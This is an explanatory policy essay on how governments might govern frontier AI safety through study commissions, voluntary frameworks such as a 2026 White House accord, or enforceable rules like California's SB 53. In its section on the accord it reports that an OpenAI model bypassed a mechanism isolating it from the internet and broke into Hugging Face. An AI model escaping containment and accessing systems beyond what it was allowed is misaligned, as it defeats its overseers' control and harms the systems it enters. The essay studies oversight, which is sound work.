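# Commissions, voluntary frameworks or enforceable rules: choosing the instrument for AI safety policy

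## What commissions, voluntary frameworks and enforceable rules are

AI safety policy is public policy meant to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or operators losing control of a system. Most of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A government that wants those companies to be careful can appoint a body to study the problem, agree voluntary commitments with them, or make rules and enforce them. Many governments do some of each. People disagree over which should come first and how far each can be relied on, and unclear terms make the disagreement worse.

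### The instruments

A study body is a commission, task force or expert panel that investigates a question and recommends what to do about it. It may hold hearings and order research. It then writes a report, which the government that requested it can ignore.

"Commission" can also mean a regulatory commission, a permanent agency that makes and enforces rules for a field. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, inspects them and can order one to shut down. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, President Carter appointed a study commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which recommended replacing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with an agency under a single administrator. Carter was free to reject that advice, and he kept the regulator as a commission. Kemeny's commission dissolved after it reported. When a politician calls for "an AI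 commission", the term could mean either kind. If the proposed commission could not order a company to do anything, it is a study body, and people who want strict regulation and people who want none can both support it.

A voluntary framework is a set of commitments or guidance that companies may adopt and may drop without legal penalty. A company's reasons to comply are its reputation, its customers' demands, and the prospect that government will impose rules if voluntary action falls short, which scholars of regulation call the regulatory threat. President Trump described the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 as "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), a description that fits all voluntary frameworks. A company that publicly claims to follow a code and does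 not may break consumer-protection law, but the offence is the false claim, and the unsafe practice itself remains legal.

An enforceable rule is a legal duty backed by a body that can check compliance and impose a penalty or an order. A duty that nobody checks works in practice much like a voluntary framework. Checking alone doesn't make a rule enforceable either. The White House accord provides for an external audit, in which an outside party checks a company's safety practices, but the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board. Under an enforceable rule, some of those reports, or the failings in them, would reach an authority with power to act.

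Some instruments are hybrids. A self-regulatory organisation, for example, is an industry body that sets and polices standards for its members, often under the supervision of a government agency. It belongs with the voluntary frameworks if a company can leave it and stay in business, and with the enforceable rules otherwise.

Recent American cases give an idea of how long each instrument takes to set up. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said he and the president were summoning the heads of AI companies. The companies signed the accord two weeks later. The White House task force on AI adopted its charter on 15 October and, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), has 120 days to do its work. California passed its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53),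 in 2025. More than a year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still listed which companies the policy should cover among the design choices facing the state.

| | Study body | Voluntary framework | Enforceable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms | The government sets the questions; the members write the recommendations | Companies, government or a standards body, often jointly | A legislature, or an agency using powers that the legislature gave it |
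| Whom it binds | Nobody | Companies that sign, and only morally | Every company within the law's scope, willing or not |
| Who checks | Usually nobody follows up the recommendations | The company itself, or an auditor it hires | An agency or a court, sometimes with the help of auditors |
| What follows a breach | Nothing: the government may ignore the report | Bad publicity, and perhaps a push for legislation | A fine, an order or a ban on sale |
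| How the terms change | The government issues a new mandate | The parties agree a new text, or a company walks away | The legislature amends the law, or the agency rewrites its rule |
| Time to set up | Days or weeks to appoint, months or years to report | Weeks, where the companies are willing | Commonly a year or more, then further time to put into practice |

### Three designs of rule

Enforceable rules vary considerably, and much of the disagreement over whether regulation can suit a fast-moving technology is about how to design the rules.

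A prescriptive rule states exactly what a company or person must do. For example, a building code may require a smoke alarm in every bedroom. An inspector can check compliance just by looking at the ceiling, but if somebody invents a better device, builders must keep fitting smoke alarms until the authorities amend the code.

A performance standard sets the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose how to achieve it. In car safety, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator, crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, measures what happens to the dummies, and prescribes national standards, as described in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A standard of this kind can cap the force that reaches a dummy's chest in a collision at a given speed, and the carmaker can meet it with a better airbag or a softer front end.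 Such standards depend on an agreed measure of harm and a test that predicts it. AI has no agreed equivalent for most of the dangers that worry governments.

A management-based rule requires a company to write, follow and document its own plan for controlling a risk. An American meat-packing plant, for example, must identify where contamination could enter its process, decide how to prevent it, and keep records for inspectors. This kind of rule suits fields in which companies know far more than the regulator. It is also the easiest kind to comply with formally without controlling the risk, because judging whether a plan is good is harder than checking that an alarm is installed.

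SB 53 belongs mostly to this last type. As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the law relies on frontier developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers public bodies to verify the companies' claims. People who warn that regulation will freeze AI in its present form tend to have prescriptive rules in mind. Their warning applies much less to a rule that lets a company rewrite its own plan, but with such a rule there is more reason to worry that the company will write itself an easy plan.

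### The evidence dilemma

A government has to decide when to use whichever instrument it prefers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science of general-purpose AI, describes this difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act before they have much evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait, a sudden leap in AI capabilities may leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the source of SB 53's "trust but verify" approach, adopted this framing as one of its foundations.

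A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* changed the wording to say that early action might be harmful as well as useless. It attributes the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information asymmetries that limit outsiders' access to evidence. These asymmetries matter for the choice of instrument. If governments lacked evidence only because the technology is new, they would eventually get it by waiting. But they won't get information held by companies unless the companies choose to disclose it or someone makes them.

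The dilemma can also serve as an excuse for delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that calls for better evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s, and that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. They want the first regulation to aim at producing evidence, and list 15 goals for it. This makes the dilemma less severe, since a needless disclosure duty is a relatively small burden and a government can repeal it. It does not help with a decision to halt a model, where a mistake in either direction could do great harm. For these decisions, the 2025 international report mentioned two partial remedies then in development. One was frameworks that trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and the other was frameworks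 that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The problem is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described it for technology in general and called it the dilemma of control. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is apparent, change has become slow and costly. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reprints this sentence, his best known, in full.

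Collingridge never set this out as a formal argument. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, did it for him, roughly as follows:

1. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they unfold.
2. Early prediction fails, because nobody can reliably foresee the consequences.
3. Late reaction fails, because by then the technology has become rigid.
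4. Therefore the attempt at control fails.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have known about smog or leaded petrol. Those problems are now well known, but the car is hard to change because so many other technologies have grown up around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that change is also politically hard because a successful technology attracts groups with an interest in its continued use.

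Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to forecast better, so he challenged the third premise. He argued that societies should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes are discovered quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects, with good reason, that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without estimating how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge had declared that very forecast impossible. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy instead treats prediction as a matter of degree. Most technologies are neither completely unpredictable nor understood too late, and while knowledge is scarce, a society should make sure that some of the options it pursues are reversible.

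The historical record also counts against the strict form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of experience and finds that industrial countries managed many technological risks well. Sometimes the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with pollutants from combustion. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the risks were harder to know, and operators and regulators compensated with layers of redundant precaution. Regulators often lagged, as when they let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up. The article counts catching up afterwards as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also names artificial intelligence among the harder cases, which are diffuse and weakly defined technologies for which a rule can easily hit the wrong target or leave a loophole. The article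 predates today's frontier models, which are a narrower target than "AI" as a whole, so this judgement may be somewhat too pessimistic about rules aimed at them.

The evidence dilemma differs slightly from Collingridge's. In his, the technology becomes harder to change over time, while Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that hasty governments risk entrenching ineffective policies. Both can happen at once. The first risk is a reason to act early, and the second is a reason to wait or to choose an instrument that is easy to undo. A voluntary framework meets the second concern very well because its authors can easily correct it, but a company can abandon it just as easily.

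### What CAISI does

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is not a regulator, though it looks more like an AI regulator than any other American body. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and SSTI reported that the department renamed it and adjusted its priorities. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation.

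The centre's main work is testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which government staff evaluate models before public release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, which lets testers see the models' full capabilities. The centre concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

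CAISI is best thought of as the technical arm of a voluntary framework. Developers submit models under voluntary agreements, and the results lead to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists no power to approve a model, block its release or fine its maker. One of the listed tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The car-safety regulator also runs tests, but its standards bind carmakers. If CAISI found that a model gave real help with a chemical weapon, it could tell the developer and the rest of the government, but someone else would have to order the model withheld, under some other law.

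The US centre is small, with a budget that ABC News put at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed an earlier account of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there, which a White House official attributed to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it prominence and perhaps money. The halt in publishing may be more serious, because the centre cannot issue orders as a regulator can and has little influence unless others believe its results.

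### The position in December 2026

The United States now has all of these instruments. The White House task force has a mandate to coordinate federal policy, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), and is due to finish its 120 days in mid-February 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed the accord, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The administration also finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing models in August, which, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), it did not release to the public. The bills in Congress range from a duty to publish safety frameworks to a power for the Department of Homeland Security to order a model shut down, but none had a critical mass of support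 when Roll Call surveyed them in mid-September. California's SB 53 is law and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including American companies.

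## The case for studying first

People who want a commission before a law argue that Congress knows too little to write a good rule, that the parties are too far apart to pass one that would last, and that a bad rule would be hard to get rid of. They do not usually claim that AI is safe. The fullest recent statement of this case is Zoë Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026). Baird was senior counselor for technology to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and is now a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

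### What a commission could add

Few members of Congress know how a laboratory tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and they have little time to learn because they also vote on subjects as varied as farm subsidies and submarines. At a House hearing, each member typically gets five minutes for questions. A commission would have members of Congress work with engineers, former officials and public-interest groups for months.

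Legislators don't have to become AI experts themselves. As opponents of studying first can point out, Congress often regulates things it does not understand. For nuclear power, it created an agency and left the agency to hire physicists. But Congress would still have to decide which agency should be responsible for AI, what evidence the agency could demand and what it could forbid, and none of these questions is settled.

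One argument for starting with a commission is that it can help the parties agree. When a member of one party sponsors a bill, the other party has reasons to oppose it whatever its merits. When members of both parties have signed a commission's report, each side can vote for its recommendations without giving the other a victory. The resulting law is also more likely to last beyond the next election, which matters to companies that must plan around it.

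A mistaken law is also hard to undo. Repealing it takes the same majorities as passing it, and by the time its faults are clear, some people will want to keep it. Companies that have paid to comply may like a rule that their smaller rivals cannot afford. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, has this kind of outcome in mind when he supports resisting both overregulation and regulatory capture, in which companies control the rules meant to restrain them, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*.

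### Baird's commission

Baird wants Congress to establish a bipartisan commission and give it six months to produce an initial report. Its members would include the leaders of the congressional committees for technology, commerce and national security, former government officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, AI developers among them. Congress would put four questions to it:

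1. What is the federal government's role, what capabilities does it have, and which must it build urgently? This includes what emergency action it can take in the meantime.
2. What are the responsibilities of those who develop AI and those who deploy it, and how should government enforce each?
3. How should developers, government agencies and allied countries share information, so that regulators see risks before they turn into harm?
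4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including agreements with China?

All of these are about how to regulate. Baird considers it settled that AI should be regulated, because the people who build it are warning of catastrophe and asking for rules, which industries don't typically do. But George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors, so a company's request for rules is weak evidence that its product is dangerous. The developers' warnings may still be right, but the commission would need evidence other than the developers' willingness to be regulated.

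Baird says the government should take some steps right away rather than wait six months. Her examples are a requirement for embedded independent reviewers and a government safety review, which go well beyond the present voluntary testing. A requirement needs legal authority, so either Congress would have to pass a short law before the commission began its work or the administration would have to find the power in an existing law. Her proposal is therefore less of an alternative to enforceable rules than its title suggests, because it calls for a small rule first and a large one after the study.

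Baird's precedents come from national security. After the Cold War, when some in Congress thought the Central Intelligence Agency had lost its purpose, a congressional commission recommended turning the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as terrorism. In 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird formerly led, convened a task force, which drafted a plan within six months for intelligence agencies to share more information. The 9/11 Commission absorbed the task force's recommendations over the next 20 months, and they became law. Baird has picked successes, and commissions as a whole have a more mixed record. Her cases also differ from AI in a way that matters for timing, because both commissions set out to reform agencies that already existed and kept working during the study. Congress also acted on the most obvious danger first, putting airport screening under federal control in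 November 2001, a year before it created the 9/11 Commission.

Baird published her proposal on 23 October 2026 and hoped that a new Congress would be ready to legislate by spring. If that Congress creates the commission when it takes office in January, the initial report will be due in July.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House already has a study body. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the companies signed the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff and will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious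 organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members. In its report, the task force is supposed to set out AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government is responsible for.

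Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority. Despite its name, it is a study body that also has to follow up the accord.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started the 120-day window. The members agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, an outside panel. Gold lists the three areas in which the council is to evaluate risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military or harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". Clayton told CNBC that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, would lead a risk study. According to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), the Force also set up three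 committees. Michael's covers reporting and response, Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement and responsibility. Michael is to develop a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that, according to the White House, the participants did not discuss any new laws or rules. The leaders warned AI companies that week that delayed notification and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". But the Force cannot punish anybody, and Clayton said that enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. Those agencies can act only if a company has broken an existing law, and warning the government late may not break one.

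Its most visible product since then came on 3 December, when the six companies that signed the accord agreed dates for carrying out their commitments, starting with 31 December. The pledges remain voluntary (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The Force and the companies also stated that recent AI advances pose no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography (The News International, *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026). In November the Justice Department launched a unit with nearly the same name, the Super Intelligence Task Force, to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors" (Bonk, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

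Judged by the arguments for commissions, the Force does well on speed. It went from announcement to charter in 11 days, and its senior officials can act on their own advice where the executive branch already has the power. It does much less to build agreement between the parties, because its leaders all serve under one president. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that one of the Force's aims is to prevent overregulation. Nguyen, who approves of that aim, still expects the Force to assess whether the government needs new powers to back up industry self-regulation. A recommendation for such powers would be hard to dismiss as the work of people who like regulation, but if the Force recommended none, critics would say that the answer was fixed in advance.

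### The option value of waiting

These arguments all rest on the idea that a government should keep its options open until it knows more. Economists made this idea precise in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered land that a planner can either preserve or permanently develop. If the planner will know more next year about what the land is worth, preserving it now has a value beyond this year's benefits, because the planner can still develop it later. A planner who compares only average costs and average benefits will therefore develop too much land, even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. Claude Henry reached the same result independently in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied it to business. A company that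 can postpone an irreversible investment holds something like a financial option, which it gives up by investing. The expected return should therefore cover the value of that option as well as the cost of the investment.

Someone who thinks rules are permanent can treat regulation as an irreversible investment of this kind. A simple example with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how strong the argument is. Suppose a technology is dangerous with probability 0.3. A rule would prevent all harm and cost 10 a year, and the government is planning for two years. If it waits, a year of study will reveal whether the technology is dangerous, but if it is, harm of size H will occur during that year.

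Suppose first that nobody can repeal the rule. Acting now then costs 20, whether or not the technology is dangerous. Waiting costs nothing if the technology is harmless. If it is dangerous, society suffers H in the first year and pays 10 for the rule in the second. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.3(H + 10), which is less than 20 only when H is below about 57.

Now suppose the government can repeal the rule after a year, and researchers continue the study while the rule is in force. The rule costs 10 for the first year, and another 10 only if the study finds danger. The expected cost of acting is 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13, and waiting is now cheaper only when H is below about 33.

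The gap between 20 and 13 is the option value. It equals the 70% chance that the technology is harmless, multiplied by the 10 that an unrepealable rule would waste in the second year. If the rule can be repealed, the option value disappears, and the government can compare the rule's first-year cost, 10, with the harm it expects in that year, 0.3H, which are equal when H is 33.

Whether a rule can be repealed matters more over a longer period. If the rule would last ten years, the threshold for an unrepealable rule rises from 57 to about 243, while the threshold for a repealable one stays at 33. So two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to wait, because one expects a bad law to last for decades and the other expects Congress to fix it. A government has some control over which of them is right, because it can include a sunset clause, under which the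 rule expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

### Studies that settle nothing, and harm that lasts

So far we have assumed a perfect study, which favors studying first. The next table varies this and other assumptions. In it, a dangerous technology does harm H in every year without a rule.

| Assumption | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Waiting wins if H is below |
|---|---|---|---|
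| No repeal; the study settles the question | 20 | 0.3(H + 10) | about 57 |
| Repeal after a year; the study settles the question | 13 | 0.3(H + 10) | about 33 |
| No repeal; the study has an even chance of settling it | 20 | 0.3H + 6.5 | 45 |
| The study settles nothing | 20 | 0.3H + 10 | about 33 |
| Repeal after a year; only the rule produces evidence | 13 | 0.6H | about 22 |
| No repeal; first-year harm continues in the second year | 20 | 0.3(2H + 10) | about 28 |
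| Repeal after a year; first-year harm continues | 13 | 0.3(2H + 10) | about 17 |

If the study settles nothing, the government enters the second year knowing no more than it did in the first, after a year of possible harm. The threshold falls to 33 even for a rule that nobody can repeal. Below 33, the rule is not worth its cost in either year, so the government has no reason to wait. It should decide not to regulate unless it learns something new.

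The same is true if the study produces an answer but the government would not act on it. Information has value for a decision only if some possible finding would change that decision. The study keeps its value if the reported aim of preventing overregulation means that the Force will look for the lightest rule that works. But if the aim rules out a binding rule whatever the study finds, the 120 days will not help the government choose between acting and waiting, although they may still produce useful advice on other things.

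A quick study helps if it is conclusive. If the government could learn the truth in four months, roughly the time the Force has, waiting would risk only a third of a year's harm, and the threshold for an unrepealable rule would rise from 57 to 150. But four months is a short time to settle a question that international panels of scientists have left open, and the companies hold some of the missing evidence.

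That last problem can reverse the standard argument, which assumes that the government learns by waiting. If companies disclose what they know only under a legal duty, as Casper and colleagues' case for evidence-seeking regulation implies, the government learns by acting. The evidence that a repealable rule produces then offsets part of the rule's burden, and waiting is better only if H is below about 22. But if a rule kept models off the market, and nobody could learn how dangerous they are without seeing them in use, a year under the rule would teach the government nothing. A repealable rule would then be no better than a permanent one, and the threshold would go back up to 57. A disclosure duty is therefore much easier to defend at an early stage than a ban, even if both have the same expiry date.

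The thresholds are lower for harm that cannot be undone. If the damage of the first year continues through the second, they roughly halve, and each further year of lasting damage lowers them again. For a catastrophe, it is easier to calculate how unlikely the danger must be for waiting to make sense. If H is 1,000, a hundred times the yearly cost of the rule, waiting is better only if the probability of danger is under 2% for a permanent rule and under 1% for a repealable one. Someone who puts the probability at 5% should therefore act in both cases.

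In Arrow and Fisher's example, the developer was the one doing something irreversible, and the option they wanted to protect was keeping the valley. The closest equivalent in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because once people have downloaded them no developer or government can get them all back. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) puts both kinds of permanence into one model, where the sunk costs of a policy are a reason to delay it and lasting environmental damage is a reason to hurry. The theory does not determine which is larger, and people who cite option value only against regulation leave out the lasting damage.

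### Learning how to regulate

The example is unfair to Baird in one respect, because its study is meant to find out whether the technology is dangerous, while she wants a commission to find out what kind of regulation would work. The Force's commissioned report is closer to the example, since it evaluates risk.

Baird's kind of study can be worth a great deal. Suppose everyone knows that a technology will do harm H in each year without a working rule. Two rules are possible, each costing 10 a year. Only one works, and it will take a year's study to find out which. Over two years, a government that picks a rule now and cannot change it pays 20 and has an even chance of suffering 2H, for an expected cost of 20 + H. A government that waits suffers H in the first year and pays 10 for the right rule in the second, for a total of H + 10. Waiting costs 10 less, however large H is. This is perhaps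 the best argument for a commission, because it holds even if AI is as dangerous as the most worried people think.

The case for studying first depends heavily on the assumption that the legislature can neither amend the rule nor guess well. If Congress can replace a failed design after a year, acting now leads to a loss of 20 + 0.5H, and waiting is better only when H is below 20. The same threshold applies if the rule is permanent but the first guess has a three-in-four chance of being right. Some of the designs under discussion are also fairly likely to be right. Reviewers inside a laboratory would be useful under almost any later system, which is presumably why Baird would require them before the commission has met.

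Other choices are harder to guess correctly and harder to reverse. One is where to put the government's testing staff, who report informally to the White House. Congress could decide by statute whether they should answer to the president, the Commerce Department or a new agency, but moving them again after they had built up procedures and relationships with the companies would take time and probably lead some to leave. Six months of study therefore seems worth the delay, provided that testing continues in the meantime.

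## The case for voluntary frameworks

Voluntary commitments can start at once. A commission takes months to report, and Congress may take years to act on its advice, while companies keep training models in the meantime. Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that the companies understand the technology better than any official, that the parties can change the terms within weeks, and that no legislation is needed. Many also fear that heavy rules would protect large companies from smaller competitors or slow a country down relative to its rivals.

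### The White House accord

The American accord took about a week from idea to signature. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape the text. Six companies signed on 29 September. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the White House lunch that day, but their companies did not sign.

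The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the Super Intelligence Force agreed the first ones, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

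| Layer | What the company promises | Dates agreed on 3 December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cyberattack and biological and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
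| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | What the team can stop |
| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes faults | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

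A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already follow several of these practices. Checking the controls may therefore be worth more than the controls themselves. One OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

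Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the accord, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta signed only the accord. The shared alerts go further than the accord's four layers, in which reports stay inside the company. The accord is firmer about outside audits and, unlike the Paris Call, now has dates. Neither document sets a common limit on how dangerous a model may be. The Paris Call crosses borders without a treaty, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

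Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the American accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls it "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered. In August he criticised another voluntary scheme, the administration's unpublished testing framework, for failing to address what it was meant to achieve (*Cato’s Londoño: Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won’t Reassure Anyone*). The accord does somewhat better in this respect, since it is public and names the dangers to monitor, but it does not define how safe a model should be.

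### Soft law

Legal scholars call such commitments soft law, meaning that they set out what companies should do but governments cannot directly enforce them. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued for using soft law in *'Soft Law' Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Legislatures and agencies move slowly, while AI changes quickly and is used in so many industries that no single agency has authority over all of it. A code of conduct doesn't depend on an agency's authority. Companies and governments can adopt such codes quickly, revise them when they go out of date, try several at once and apply them in many countries.

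Marchant concedes that companies can ignore soft law, that its wording is often vague, and that a company may sign up just to look responsible. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez later collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI in *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and found that fewer than a third publicly mentioned any means of enforcement. But if binding law will come late or not at all, a weak code is the only realistic alternative to having none.

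The December dates illustrate the flexibility that Marchant values. Critics fairly complained that the accord had no timetable, and the parties added one nine weeks after signing. The parties could postpone the January dates just as quickly at another meeting.

House Speaker Mike Johnson has offered two reasons why Congress struggles to do the same. He told reporters that technological advances and "elusive" consensus had made an earlier House task force's legislative proposals obsolete, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The task force had reported in December 2024, less than two years earlier. Technological change can also make a detailed voluntary framework obsolete if nobody updates it. The clearest advantage of voluntary frameworks is that they don't need consensus in Congress, so six companies and a president can reach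 an agreement without 60 votes in the Senate.

Companies' knowledge of their models is a good reason to let them write the safeguards, but it is not a reason to let them drop the safeguards later. A company's engineers can watch a model's behaviour during training, well before an outside tester receives it, and can adjust a safeguard as they learn, and President Trump told reporters that it is hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Under a management-based rule, such as California's SB 53, companies can still write the safeguards but may not ignore them. The accord's external audits also depend on outsiders being able to learn enough to judge.

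### Incumbents and rivals

Rules with fixed costs are hardest on small companies. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, and one with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Investors might then refuse to fund the smaller company, and the larger one would have fewer competitors.

Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Voluntary terms can also favour incumbents, because incumbents usually help write them. When the White House presented its testing framework to the major AI companies in August, smaller laboratories were unhappy that it was private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Without access to the framework, small developers would struggle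 to prepare for the tests.

Londoño's main worry about cost is that companies will face a different law in every state. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), on a frontier AI framework proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell, he argues that a single federal law could benefit both consumers and industry if it replaced the state laws. So even a supporter of self-regulation may prefer some federal legislation to a different law in each state.

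The argument about rivals is mostly about China. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump described AI as a race with no "second place" and said that the United States could not stifle a technology in which it was leading. If American rules let Chinese companies take the lead, the most capable models would come from developers those rules do not cover. The risk depends on the rule. An audit that runs alongside training causes little delay. A 90-day hold before release delays each model by at most 90 days, while a ban on training larger models could make the country lose its lead.

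Competition also makes voluntary restraint harder. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors, whatever China does. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but that companies may avoid cooperating for fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A statute avoids this difficulty because it binds all the competitors at once, without requiring an agreement among them.

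### Why a company would comply

Companies sometimes restrain themselves when the law doesn't require it. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. One motive for such caution is reputation. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

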